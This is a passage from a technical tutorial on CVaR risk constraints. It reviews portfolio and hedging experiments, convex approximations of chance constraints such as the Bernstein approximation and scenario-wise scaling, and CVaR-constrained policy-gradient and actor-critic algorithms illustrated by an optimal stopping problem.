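If the losses and the objective are linear in x, this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably even when it is large. The losses do not need to follow a normal distribution. Uryasev presents the constraint in this form in *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, and *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) still uses the same construction to minimise CVaR.

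The program grows with the number of scenarios, which has to be large when losses are rare. Luxenberg, Pérez-Piñeiro and colleagues (2025), in *An Operator Splitting Method for Large-Scale CVaR-Constrained Quadratic Programs*, consider general-purpose solvers impractical for the largest problems. Their method alternates between solving a system of linear equations and moving the scenario losses to the nearest values that satisfy the CVaR limit. It was several orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose solvers on problems with up to millions of scenarios.

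### The portfolio experiment

Rockafellar and Uryasev first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. An investor divides money between the S&P 500 index, long-term US government bonds and shares in small companies, and requires an expected return of 1.1% a month. Returns follow a joint normal distribution, so VaR and CVaR each equal the mean loss plus a constant times the standard deviation. When the return requirement is binding, the mean is fixed, so the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest VaR and the lowest CVaR. This portfolio holds 45.2% in the index, 11.6% in bonds and 43.2% in small companies. Its CVaR is 9.7% of its value at ε = 0.10, 11.6% at ε = 0.05 and 15.3% at ε = 0.01.

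They then solved the linear program with between 1,000 and 20,000 sampled scenarios. With ordinary random sampling, the estimated CVaR differed from the true minimum by up to 5.1%, or up to 1.1% with 20,000 scenarios. A Sobol sequence, which spreads the sample points more evenly than random sampling, kept the error below 0.6% with 10,000 or more scenarios. The longest run took a minute and a half on a 300 MHz computer.

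The program estimated the holdings less accurately than the CVaR. With 5,000 random scenarios at ε = 0.01, it put 64% in the index and 4% in bonds, yet its CVaR estimate was only 1.1% too low. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that risk near the optimum changes little with the holdings, so several quite different portfolios are almost equally good.

All 15 estimates from the Sobol sequence were below the true minimum. The worst, 8.2% too low, came from 1,000 scenarios at ε = 0.01, where only ten scenarios make up the tail. Some underestimation is expected because the program picks the portfolio and the ν that minimize the estimate on the sample. This matters more for a constraint than for an objective, because a portfolio that just meets the limit on the sample will often exceed it in reality.

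### The hedging experiment

With normal returns, the investor could have found the same portfolio by minimising variance. The second test used a portfolio whose losses a normal distribution fits badly. Mausser and Rosen had studied this portfolio before, and it contained 11 positions in Komatsu and Mitsubishi shares and in options on those shares. At ε = 0.05, its one-day VaR was 657,816 and its CVaR was 2,022,060.

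Mausser and Rosen had hedged the portfolio by changing one position at a time to minimise VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev did the same for CVaR and found similar hedges. They then adjusted four Komatsu options together, letting each position vary between plus and minus its original size.

| Portfolio (ε = 0.05) | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 657,816 | 2,022,060 |
| Best change to one Mitsubishi call option | −205,927 | 1,183,040 |
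| Best change to any single position | −1,200,000 | 363,556 |
| Best joint change to four positions | −1,400,000 | 37,335 |

A negative VaR is a gain. After the change to the Mitsubishi option, the portfolio gains at least 205,927 with probability 0.95, but in the remaining 5% of cases it loses an average of 1,183,040.

The joint hedge reduced CVaR by 98%, compared with 82% for the best single-position hedge. It left two of the four positions unchanged and reversed the sign of the other two. Rockafellar and Uryasev computed the hedges by minimising F directly, using a method for functions with kinks. This method needs no extra variable for each scenario, so the joint hedge had only five unknowns, the four positions and ν. The joint hedge took four to eight minutes to compute, while each single-position hedge took less than one minute. The experiment shows that the formula can handle several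 positions at once, but it does not test the hedges on later prices.

### Distributions with lumps of probability

The 2000 paper assumed that no single loss has positive probability. Sampled scenarios always break this assumption, and Rockafellar and Uryasev dropped it in their 2002 paper. If a loss exactly equal to the VaR has positive probability, "the mean above VaR" can include all of that probability or none of it, whereas CVaR splits it.

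Neither reading gives a coherent measure. Hazard A alone has a VaR of zero, so its mean at or above VaR is its ordinary mean, 4, as is B's. For the two together, the VaR is 100 and the mean at or above it is 102, which is more than 4 + 4. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warned that definitions which agree for continuous losses can differ, and lose coherence, when the distribution has jumps.

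The minimisation formula needs no change for lumps. The slope of F jumps at a lump, and F is smallest where the slope passes from negative to positive, as at ν = 10 in the example. Sometimes the slope is zero over a whole interval. At ε = 0.02, F = 100 for every ν from 10 to 100, so the CVaR is 100, and the VaR is 10, the lower end of the interval. An optimiser may then return a ν above the VaR, but the CVaR is still correct.

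For the three-outcome cost, the mean at or above VaR jumps from 28 to 100 as ε falls below 0.02, while CVaR rises to 100 gradually. When a single worst scenario has probability greater than ε, CVaR equals that scenario's cost. An estimate of CVaR at ε = 0.05 from ten equally weighted episodes is therefore just the cost of the worst episode.

The 2002 paper tested a CVaR constraint on real prices by using 30 stocks from the S&P 100 to track the index. The program minimised the average deviation from the index over 600 days, subject to a limit on the CVaR at ε = 0.10 of the shortfall below the index. Rockafellar and Uryasev then followed each portfolio for the next 100 days.

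| CVaR limit in the first 600 days | Average deviation, first 600 days | Average deviation, next 100 days | CVaR, next 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (not binding) | 0.72% | 2.73% | 4.89% |
| 1% | 0.83% | 1.65% | 3.89% |
| 0.5% | 1.11% | 0.86% | 2.63% |
| 0.3% | 1.28% | 0.79% | 2.17% |
| 0.1% | 1.48% | 0.80% | 1.89% |

Under the 0.5% limit, the worst tenth of the 600 days consisted of the 54 days with losses above the VaR and six of the 14 days with losses exactly equal to it. Such ties are common because solutions of linear programs lie at corners where many inequalities hold with equality.

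Tighter limits lowered the CVaR on later data, but every portfolio still exceeded its limit there, the one with the strictest limit by a factor of 19. The constraint held exactly for the 600 days in the program, but that did not guarantee it would hold for the next 100. Tighter limits also improved the average deviation on later data in this data set, but not in several others.

### Where learned policies differ

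The formula holds for any random cost, including that of a learned policy. For fixed θ, F is still convex in ν, and any ν with F(ν) ≤ ℓ shows that the constraint holds. F is also an expectation, so an agent can estimate its gradient from sampled episodes, as in the actor-critic methods described later.

Convexity in the decision does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Rockafellar and Uryasev require the distribution of the random inputs to be independent of x. A small investor meets this condition because the investor's holdings do not affect prices, so one set of price scenarios works for every portfolio. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) points out that in reinforcement learning the parameters θ also control the distribution of the outcomes. For example, a robot that turns left instead of right meets different obstacles. Episodes recorded under one θ have the wrong probabilities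 for another, so there is no fixed list of scenarios to put into a linear program.

Randomising between two policies also differs from splitting money between two assets. The split averages the assets' losses within each scenario, and CVaR is convex under this averaging. Randomising mixes the policies' loss distributions instead, and *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) proves that the CVaR of such a mixture is never below the weighted average of the separate CVaRs.

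The earlier coin toss between the three-outcome cost and a guaranteed cost of 46 is an example. Each cost has a CVaR of 46, but the mixture has a CVaR of 56.8. Let θ be the probability that an agent chooses the policy with the guaranteed cost. With ℓ = 50, the constraint holds at θ = 0 and θ = 1 but fails at θ = 0.5. The permitted values of θ therefore have a gap in the middle, and an agent that improves its policy in small steps may get stuck on the worse side.

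*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) finds the same concavity in all other spectral measures, so switching to one of them does not restore convexity. The mean avoids the gap in this example because the mean cost of a mixture equals the weighted average of the two means. But when θ represents the weights of a neural network, even the mean cost is generally not convex in θ.

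## A loss-probability limit: CVaR as a safe substitute for a chance constraint

Many safety requirements limit how often something goes wrong but not how badly. For example, a power company may promise to meet demand in 99.9% of hours. Such a promise is a chance constraint, P(Z > ℓ) ≤ ε. Chance constraints are usually hard to optimise under, so a common remedy is to impose CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ instead. CVaR is never below VaR, so every decision that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint. Engineers call a substitute with this property a safe approximation.

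Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, derived this substitute from first principles and tested a related one on a portfolio problem. An investor divides one dollar among 65 assets. One is cash, which keeps its value, and the other 64 have expected profits between 0 and 10%, with higher expected profits carrying more risk. The investor wants to maximize the profit that the portfolio will reach with probability at least 95%. If Z is the loss, this means finding the portfolio with the smallest ℓ for which P(Z > ℓ) ≤ 0.05, where a negative ℓ is a profit.

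### Why the permitted set is usually not convex

The two loans in the previous section fail independently, each with probability 0.04, and a loan that holds all the money loses 100 if it fails. Suppose the investor must keep P(Z > 25) at or below 0.05. A portfolio with at least three quarters of the money in one loan meets this limit, because the loss exceeds 25 only if the larger loan fails, which has probability 4%. If the money is divided more evenly, either loan's failure costs more than 25, and the probability of at least one failure is 7.84%. The permitted portfolios therefore form two separate sets, and the more diversified portfolios between them are excluded.

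The same thing happens with any list of scenarios. If there are 100 equally likely scenarios and ε = 0.05, the cost may exceed ℓ in any five of them. Suppose the cost in each scenario is convex in the decision. Then, for a fixed choice of five, the decisions that keep the cost at or below ℓ in the other 95 form a convex set. But there are about 75 million ways to choose the five, and the permitted set is the union of these convex sets, which is generally not convex.

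Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, report that the general chance-constrained problem is NP-hard. This means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a solution whose objective value is within a constant factor of the optimum.

The main exception is a normally distributed cost. The chance constraint at ε = 0.05 is then the same as

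mean of Z + 1.64 × standard deviation of Z ≤ ℓ

which is convex in a portfolio's holdings. Convexity alone is not enough, because the optimiser must also be able to compute the probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro give the example of a linear cost whose coefficients are uniformly distributed over a box. The permitted set is convex for ε below one half, but computing the probability accurately is itself intractable when there are many coefficients.

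### From the indicator to CVaR

The probability P(Z > ℓ) is the expectation of an indicator, which equals 1 when Z exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. The indicator jumps at ℓ, and this jump destroys convexity. Nemirovski and Shapiro put a convex function above it. For any t > 0, consider the ramp

[1 + (Z − ℓ)/t]⁺

The ramp is zero up to Z = ℓ − t, climbs in a straight line to 1 at Z = ℓ, and keeps climbing at the same slope. It is never below the indicator, so its expectation is never below the violation probability:

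P(Z > ℓ) ≤ E[(Z − (ℓ − t))⁺] / t

If the right-hand side is at most ε for some t, the chance constraint holds. With ν = ℓ − t, the point where the ramp starts, this condition becomes E[(Z − ν)⁺] ≤ ε(ℓ − ν), which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev condition F(ν) ≤ ℓ. Choosing the best t turns it into CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ. Requiring t > 0 does not change this. Since F(ν) ≥ ν, no ν above ℓ can satisfy the condition, and ν = ℓ satisfies it only if Z never exceeds ℓ, in which case the chance constraint holds anyway.

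The three-outcome cost (0, 10 and 100, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02) shows the effect of t. With ℓ = 50, the true violation probability is 2%.

| t | Ramp starts at | Upper bound on P(Z > 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.6% |
| 40 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 30 | 7.0% |

At t = 50, the ramp is also positive at the harmless cost of 10. At t = 20, it is so steep that the cost of 100 counts as 3.5 violations. At t = 40, the ramp starts at the VaR and the bound is below 5%, consistent with the CVaR of 46.

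### In what sense the bound is tightest

One could put other convex functions above the indicator. Nemirovski and Shapiro allow any function ψ of (Z − ℓ)/t that is convex, never negative and never decreasing, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 beyond zero. A convex function lies on or above its tangent lines, so ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, where a is the slope of ψ just to the right of zero. Since ψ is also never negative, ψ(z) ≥ [1 + az]⁺. This is another ramp, and a different choice of t absorbs the factor a. No function in the family can therefore give a smaller bound than the best ramp. (If a = 0, then ψ never falls below 1 and the bound is useless.)

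The proof covers only bounds that average a convex function of the excess cost, using the same function for every distribution of Z. CVaR is the tightest of these, but later papers often call it the tightest convex approximation of a chance constraint, which is too strong. For a particular distribution, the set permitted by the chance constraint may contain a larger convex set than the one CVaR permits. For example, when costs are normal, the chance constraint is already convex and requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations between the mean cost and the limit, whereas CVaR requires 2.06.

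### The Bernstein approximation

Nemirovski and Shapiro's own method replaces the ramp with the exponential function, ψ(z) = exp(z). Taking logarithms and writing β for 1/t gives the condition

(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)] + (1/β) log(1/ε) ≤ ℓ for some β > 0

This condition is the Bernstein approximation. Its first term is the entropic risk measure described earlier, and its second is a penalty that grows as ε shrinks. Because exp(z) is never below [1 + z]⁺, the Bernstein condition is stricter than the CVaR condition, so every decision that satisfies it also satisfies the CVaR condition. For a normally distributed cost and ε = 0.05, it requires a margin of 2.45 standard deviations, which allows a violation probability of only 0.7%.

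Its advantage is that it is easier to compute. If Z is a sum of independent terms, E[exp(βZ)] is a product with one factor per term, and its logarithm is a sum of one-variable functions. An optimiser can evaluate these without sampling. The expectation of the ramp does not split this way, even for simple distributions.

In the portfolio test, Nemirovski and Shapiro compared the Bernstein approximation with the scenario approach, which draws random scenarios and requires the portfolio to reach the promised profit in all of them. They estimated each portfolio's actual risk from 10,000 fresh simulations.

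| Method (ε = 0.05) | Promised profit | Observed probability of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario approach, 14,684 scenarios | 5.57% | 0.1% |
| Bernstein approximation | 5.86% | 0.2% |
| Scenario approach, tuned | 6.74% | 4.0% |
| Bernstein approximation, tuned | 6.89% | 4.3% |

In their plain form, both methods used only a small part of the permitted 5% risk. Tuning relaxed each method until its simulated risk was just inside the limit. The tuned Bernstein approximation used a risk setting of 0.3 instead of 0.05, and the tuned scenario approach used 550 scenarios. A separate calculation showed, with 99.9% confidence, that no promised profit above 7.99% was achievable within the 5% limit. An investor who insisted on a guaranteed profit would have held only cash and earned nothing.

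Nemirovski and Shapiro did not report a run with CVaR. Since a CVaR limit is less strict than the Bernstein condition, it would have guaranteed at least 5.86% if computed exactly, but the experiment does not show how much more.

The Bernstein approximation is most useful when ε is very small, because the size of the optimisation problem does not depend on ε. The promised profit was 5.00% at ε = 0.005 and 4.45% at ε = 0.001. At the confidence level used for this comparison, the scenario approach would have needed about 210,000 and 1.26 million scenarios, respectively. However, the Bernstein approximation requires independent random inputs with known distributions, and E[exp(βZ)] must be finite for some β > 0. If the cost has a Pareto tail, in which the probability of exceeding z falls only as a power of z, that expectation is infinite for every β > 0 and no decision satisfies the approximation's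 constraint.

### The violation probability under an exactly met CVaR limit

The CVaR substitute forbids some decisions that satisfy the chance constraint. One way to measure this strictness is to set CVaR exactly equal to ℓ and compute the probability that Z exceeds ℓ, which depends on the shape of the tail.

For a normal cost with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the VaR at ε = 0.05 is 1.645. The CVaR, the mean cost beyond that point, is the normal density there divided by ε, or 0.1031/0.05 = 2.063. The cost exceeds 2.063 with probability 1.96%.

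For an exponential cost with mean m, P(Z > z) = exp(−z/m). The exponential distribution has no memory, so whatever level Z has passed, the average further excess is m. CVaR is therefore VaR + m, and

P(Z > CVaR) = exp(−(VaR + m)/m) = ε/e

where e is 2.718. At ε = 0.05 this is 1.84%.

For a Pareto cost with minimum 1 and index γ > 1, P(Z > z) = z^(−γ). The mean of the outcomes beyond any level is γ/(γ − 1) times that level, so CVaR is γ/(γ − 1) times VaR, and

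P(Z > CVaR) = ε × ((γ − 1)/γ)^γ

With γ = 2, this is ε/4, or 1.25%.

| Cost distribution (ε = 0.05) | VaR | CVaR | P(Z > CVaR) | Tail fraction that would allow 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 1.96% | 0.125 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.84% | 0.136 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 1.25% | 0.20 |

In these cases, a designer who wants a 5% violation probability and imposes CVaR at ε = 0.05 thus gets a violation probability between 1.25% and 2%. The last column gives the tail fraction at which an exactly met CVaR limit would produce 5%. Using that fraction gives up the guarantee, because the fraction is correct only for the assumed tail. If the designer sets it to 0.20 on the assumption of a Pareto tail, but the cost is normally distributed, the violation probability is 8.1%.

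Other distributions can give any value between zero and ε. If the only cost comes from a rare accident, a CVaR limit is a limit on the mean cost. The limit then allows a probability of almost ε for an accident that costs barely more than ℓ, but at most 0.05% for one that costs 100 times ℓ.

The CVaR constraint can even rule out every option. In the loan example, the lowest CVaR of any split between the two loans is 51.6, so no split meets a limit of 25. If the investor may also hold cash, the limit allows at most 48% of the money in the loans, split evenly. The chance constraint would allow all of it in a single loan, with a 4% risk of losing everything.

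### Methods that reduce the conservatism

The CVaR substitute can have a low violation probability without being expensive. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) studies how the cost of the best decision grows as ε approaches zero, in problems such as choosing factory capacities to meet random demand. For light-tailed demand, such as normal or exponential, the ratio of the CVaR solution's cost to the true optimal cost approaches 1. For demand with a Pareto-type tail of index γ, the ratio in capacity problems approaches γ/(γ − 1), which is 2 for γ = 2 and 1.5 for γ = 3.

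The exponential distribution shows how this fits with the earlier figures. The violation probability stays at 37% of ε however small ε becomes. But CVaR exceeds VaR by a fixed amount m, and VaR grows as ε shrinks, so the ratio of CVaR to VaR falls from 1.33 at ε = 0.05 to 1.14 at ε = 0.001. This convergence is slow, and the CVaR constraint is still noticeably stricter than the chance constraint at ordinary values of ε.

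Deo and Murthy also found that the quantities in the CVaR solution are too large but in nearly the right proportions. They therefore shrink them all by a common factor until the violation probability reaches ε. In a test with five factories and 50 distribution centres, the CVaR quantities were about 1.12 times the optimal ones for gamma-distributed demand, which has a light tail, and about 1.93 times for Pareto-type demand with index 3. Shrinking them cut the excess cost by as much as 5 to 15 percentage points for gamma demand and 50 to 120 for Pareto-type demand, leaving it close to zero in both cases. The method needs a reliable way to compute the violation probability, and it works because doubling every capacity lets the system meet twice the demand. Neural network weights do not scale this way, so the method does not carry over directly to learned policies.

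Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming*, start instead from the fact that a chance constraint depends only on whether Z − ℓ is positive in each scenario. Multiplying Z − ℓ by a positive factor in some scenarios therefore leaves the constraint unchanged, but it changes CVaR. Scaling up the margins in the safe scenarios can offset the excess in the unsafe ones.

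In their smallest example, a planner chooses x₁ and x₂, both at least zero, to minimise 2x₁ + x₂. There are two equally likely scenarios. The first requires x₁ ≥ 1 and the second requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and with ε = 2/3 the plan may fail one of them. The best plan violates the first requirement and sets x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, for an objective of 1. The ordinary CVaR constraint requires the plan to satisfy both, which raises the objective to 2. Multiplying the second scenario's margin by a factor k greater than 3 lowers the objective to 1 + 3/k, which is 1.3 for k = 10 and approaches the true optimum as k grows.

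Jiang and Chen proved that suitable factors recover the exact optimum whenever the scenarios that the best decision strictly satisfies have a total probability above 1 − ε. Some of those scenarios then fall within the worst ε share, so their enlarged margins count toward the CVaR average. Finding the best factors is NP-hard, as expected, because it would solve the original problem. Their practical algorithms alternate between adjusting the factors and solving the scaled problem again.

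| Test problem | Average improvement over plain CVaR, scaling | Average improvement, ALSO-X# |
|---|---|---|
| Several constraints at once, 3,000 scenarios | 1.41% | 1.34% |
| Portfolio, 500 or 1,000 scenarios | 5.25% | 4.33% |

The portfolio gains from scaling were smaller at stricter limits, rising from 2.4% at ε of about 0.05 to 9.0% at about 0.30. Scaling was also slower. It took nine to twelve minutes on the first problem, while ALSO-X#, an earlier method that tightens the approximation by repeated bisection, took less than two.

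Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, compared CVaR with the original ALSO-X and the Bonferroni method for decisions that must be safe under every distribution within a given distance of the observed data. The Bonferroni method divides ε among several safety conditions and enforces each separately. None of the three methods always beats the others, and each can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

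Shrinking and scaling also remove a protection that the designer may want. The CVaR solution has a higher objective value partly because it guards against large violations, and both methods lower that value by giving up this protection. In Jiang and Chen's example, the optimal solution leaves the first scenario completely unprotected.

### Estimated and infinite costs

The proof that CVaR is a safe substitute uses the true expectation, so the guarantee does not cover an estimate from samples. Geng and Xie note that the sampled constraint is safe with enough samples, but that the number needed is unknown. For example, a policy that has an accident with probability 0.08 per episode, with a loss of 100 each time, violates the chance constraint for ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.05. The probability that 20 test episodes contain no accident is 0.92²⁰, or 19%, and in that case the estimated CVaR is zero and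 the policy appears safe. With 100 episodes, the estimate is at most 50 if there are no more than two accidents, which has a probability of about 1%. Optimisation makes such errors more likely, as in the earlier portfolio experiment.

A direct estimate of the violation probability has the same weakness. Deo and Murthy tested an optimiser that estimated this probability by counting violations in a sample of 1,000 observations of gamma-distributed demand at 30 distribution centres. A target violation probability of 5% led to a true probability of 10%, a target of 1% led to 4.7%, and even a target of 0.001% led to 3%. With N observations, the sample contains almost no violations to count once the target falls below about 1/N. Deo and Murthy suggest solving the problem at a moderate target and extrapolating the solution to stricter ones, which requires the tail to behave regularly beyond the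 data.

CVaR also fails when the cost can be infinite. If Z is infinite with probability one in a billion, its CVaR is infinite at every ε, and no decision can meet a finite limit ℓ. The chance constraint still works, because an infinite cost is just another violation. Infinite costs arise when a model assigns them to impossible situations, such as a network with no route that can meet the demand. Deo and Murthy exclude them from their CVaR analysis. A Pareto cost with an index of 1 or less is always finite, but its CVaR is also infinite because its mean is infinite.

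One could cap the cost at a large number C, but the cap would determine how strict the constraint is. With ε = 0.05, ℓ = 25 and no other costs, a cap of 1,000 permits a catastrophe probability of up to 0.125%, and a cap of 10,000 up to 0.0125%. A designer with no reason to prefer one cap to the other would do better to choose the probability directly.

### Failure probability or severity

Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events. For these, the failure probability is a better target than CVaR, provided that all failures are equally bad. For example, a spacecraft that misses its only chance to enter orbit is lost, whether it misses by a little or a lot. If Z is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, a CVaR limit below 1 is just a more complicated way to limit the failure probability. The designer can instead write E[Z] ≤ 0.05, which limits that probability exactly and is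 an ordinary limit on an average. A learning agent can estimate the gradient of E[Z] with the policy-gradient formula given earlier, although rare failures make the estimate noisy.

Severity matters when violations differ in size, as with power shortages, floods or the force with which a robot hits someone. A CVaR limit then also restricts how often very large costs occur. If costs are never negative and CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ ℓ, then for every k > 1

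P(Z ≥ kℓ) ≤ ε/k

because outcomes of that size with a higher probability would by themselves push the mean of the worst ε share above ℓ. With ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 25, a cost of 250 or more can occur in at most 0.5% of episodes, and a cost of 2,500 or more in at most 0.05%.

Some systems need both a chance constraint and a CVaR constraint. A walking robot either falls or stays upright, while the force of its contacts with people varies continuously. Its designer can limit the probability of a fall and, separately, the CVaR of the contact force, without having to decide how much force would be as bad as a fall.

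## An optimal stopping problem: policy gradient and actor-critic methods

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a problem in which a buyer decides when to buy goods. At each time step, the buyer either accepts the current price, which ends the episode, or pays a charge of 0.1 and waits. The price starts at 1. After each wait, it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. After 20 steps the buyer has to accept the current price, but never pays more than 5. A discount factor γ of 0.95 per step makes later costs count for less.

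The buyer wants to minimize the mean total cost while keeping the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at or below 3. This is an optimal stopping problem because the only decision is when to stop waiting. Replacing the cost with a payoff turns it into American option pricing, a standard test for risk-sensitive algorithms.

### The Lagrangian and its three gradients

In the general problem, the agent minimises the mean of a main cost G and has a limit ℓ on the CVaR of a separate constraint cost Z. For the buyer, G and Z are the same total. Putting the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula into the Lagrangian gives

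L(θ, ν, λ) = E[G] + λ (ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / ε − ℓ)

The algorithm looks for values of θ and ν that minimise L and a price λ ≥ 0 that maximises it. With p(τ; θ) again the probability of trajectory τ, the slopes of L are:

- in θ: E[ (G + (λ/ε)(Z − ν)⁺) × ∇log p(τ; θ) ]
- in ν: λ (1 − P(Z ≥ ν) / ε)
- in λ: ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / ε − ℓ

The gradient with respect to θ is an ordinary policy gradient for a modified cost, which is the episode's main cost plus a penalty of λ/ε for every unit by which Z exceeds ν. With ε = 0.05, the penalty is 20λ per unit.

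The algorithm holds ν fixed while updating θ, so it does not need to compute how the VaR changes with the policy. Omitting this dependence does not affect the gradient once ν has reached the VaR, because a small change in ν then has no first-order effect on L.

### One iteration

In each iteration, the policy-gradient algorithm runs N episodes under the current policy and replaces the expectations with averages. It then makes three updates, with step sizes a, b and c:

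ν ← ν − a × λ (1 − (share of episodes with Z ≥ ν) / ε)

θ ← θ − b × average of (G + (λ/ε)(Z − ν)⁺) ∇log p(τ; θ)

λ ← λ + c × (ν + (average of (Z − ν)⁺) / ε − ℓ)

Suppose the costs of 100 episodes exactly match the earlier three-outcome distribution, so 90 episodes have cost 0, eight have cost 10 and two have cost 100. Let ε = 0.05, ℓ = 25, ν = 12 and λ = 0.5.

Only 2% of the episodes cost 12 or more, so the slope in ν is 0.5 × (1 − 0.02/0.05) = 0.3, and ν falls. If ν falls below 10, the share of episodes that cost at least ν jumps to 10%, the slope becomes −0.5, and ν rises again. It therefore settles around 10, which is the VaR.

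In the update of θ, each of the two high-cost episodes has a penalty of (0.5/0.05) × 88 = 880 added to its cost, and the other 98 have none. Such gradients are noisy because all the information about the tail in this iteration comes from two episodes.

The average excess over ν is 1.76, so the slope in λ is 12 + 1.76/0.05 − 25 = 22.2. The constraint is far from satisfied, so λ rises.

After each update, the algorithm moves any variable that has left its preset range back to the nearest permitted value. The range for λ is 0 to a maximum, which was 5,000 in the experiment. If λ settles at the maximum, that maximum is probably too low to enforce the constraint, so the algorithm doubles it and continues.

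### Why the three variables move at different speeds

The step sizes shrink over time at different rates. The theory requires each sequence of step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the variables can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise eventually averages out. It also requires b/a and c/b to approach zero. For example, one could use a = k^(−0.6), b = k^(−0.8) and c = 1/k in iteration k. After a million iterations, a is about 16 times b, and b about 16 times c.

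ν moves fastest because the other two updates depend on it. If ν is far from the VaR of the current policy, the surcharge falls on the wrong episodes, and F(ν) overstates CVaR, which pushes λ up without reason. With θ and λ almost still, ν has time to find the VaR.

λ moves slowest for the same reason as under a limit on the mean: the policy needs time to respond to each price.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

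Chow and colleagues proved that the policies converge with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem. No small change to such a policy lowers its mean cost without violating the CVaR constraint, but a very different policy may be much better.

The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions and with bounded costs. Every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, whatever the policy. The action probabilities must change smoothly with θ, and at least one policy must satisfy the constraint with strict inequality. The step sizes must meet the conditions above.

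Because the variables are updated at different speeds, the proof can treat them one at a time. For fixed θ and λ, the updates of ν are a noisy version of continuous-time gradient descent on L, and they converge because L is convex in ν. The same argument applies to θ, with ν at its best value for each policy, but L is not convex in θ, so the descent may end in a local minimum. Finally, λ follows gradient ascent on the value of L at those minima. The result is a local saddle point of L, so its policy is locally optimal.

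The result is asymptotic and gives no error bound after a finite number of episodes. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) wrote that they knew of no convergence rates for algorithms with several timescales, even without a risk constraint.

### A state extended by the remaining budget

The policy-gradient algorithm updates only after complete episodes, and its estimates become noisier as episodes get longer. An actor-critic method can update at every step, but it needs a value function, and here the ordinary state is not enough to predict future costs. Whether one more unit of cost incurs the surcharge depends on how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

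Chow and colleagues therefore add the remaining cost budget s to the state x. The budget starts at ν, and after each step it becomes

s′ = (s − cost) / γ

At the end of the episode, the agent incurs a penalty of (λ/ε)(−s)⁺, which is zero unless the agent has exceeded its budget. Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, since a unit of unused budget covers more cost at a later step.

For example, suppose ν = 3 and the buyer waits twice, then pays a price of 4. The budget goes from 3 to 3.053, then 3.108, then −0.939. The overspend, discounted by three steps, is 0.939 × 0.95³ = 0.805. The buyer's total discounted cost is 0.1 + 0.095 + 3.61 = 3.805, which exceeds ν by the same 0.805.

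The final charge therefore equals the surcharge. For fixed ν and λ, the extended problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with state (x, s) and additive costs. If V(x, s) is the mean future cost from (x, s), then L = V(x₀, ν) + λ(ν − ℓ), where x₀ is the starting state.

Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that an optimal policy need not depend on the whole history of an episode. As Chow and colleagues report the result, some optimal policy uses only the time step, the current state and the discounted cost accumulated so far. For a given ν and time step, s carries the same information as the accumulated cost, so the policy needs no other record of the past.

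The policy-gradient version chooses actions from x alone, so it may miss the best policy. The buyer's problem cannot be used to measure how much this matters, because its state already includes the time step, which determines the budget when every wait costs exactly 0.1.

### Two ways to update the threshold

The critic estimates V(x, s) as a weighted sum of fixed features, of which the buyer's problem had 1,024. After each step, it computes the prediction error

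δ = cost + γ V(x′, s′) − V(x, s)

and adjusts its weights to make such errors smaller. A positive δ means that the step turned out more expensive than predicted, so the update of θ makes the chosen action less likely. The critic runs on a fourth timescale, faster than the other three.

Updating ν at every step is harder, because whether the total cost exceeds ν is unknown until the end. Chow and colleagues offer two solutions. One uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a slope by comparing values at two nearby points. Since L = V(x₀, ν) + λ(ν − ℓ), its slope in ν is approximately

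λ + (V(x₀, ν + Δ) − V(x₀, ν − Δ)) / (2Δ)

for a small Δ. Both values come from the critic, so the comparison needs no extra episodes. SPSA's usual attraction is that it perturbs many parameters at once, but with the single parameter ν it is just a finite difference. The division by 2Δ magnifies errors in the critic, so the theory requires those errors to vanish faster than Δ.

The semi-trajectory version updates θ and the critic at every step but updates ν only at the end of the episode. If the agent has used up its budget, ν rises by the step size times λ(1/ε − 1), which is 19λ for ε = 0.05. Otherwise, ν falls by the step size times λ. The two movements balance when 5% of episodes use up the budget, which again makes ν the VaR. This rule needs no critic to update ν, but it gets information about the threshold only once per episode.

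Chow and colleagues also proved that these versions converge to a locally optimal policy, under two demanding conditions. The critic's errors must vanish, which is generally impossible with a fixed set of features. The algorithm must also sample states from the discounted visiting distribution, which gives more weight to early steps. They left a proof for the more natural method, sampling states by following the policy, to future work.

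### Results for the buyer

Chow and colleagues used Boltzmann policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. They set N to 500,000 episodes, about 25,000 of which fall in the worst 5%, and ran each trained policy for 10,000 new episodes. They also trained policies under a chance constraint that allowed a cost of 3 or more in at most 5% of episodes. For these, the algorithm drops ν and adds a penalty of λ for each violation, whatever its size.

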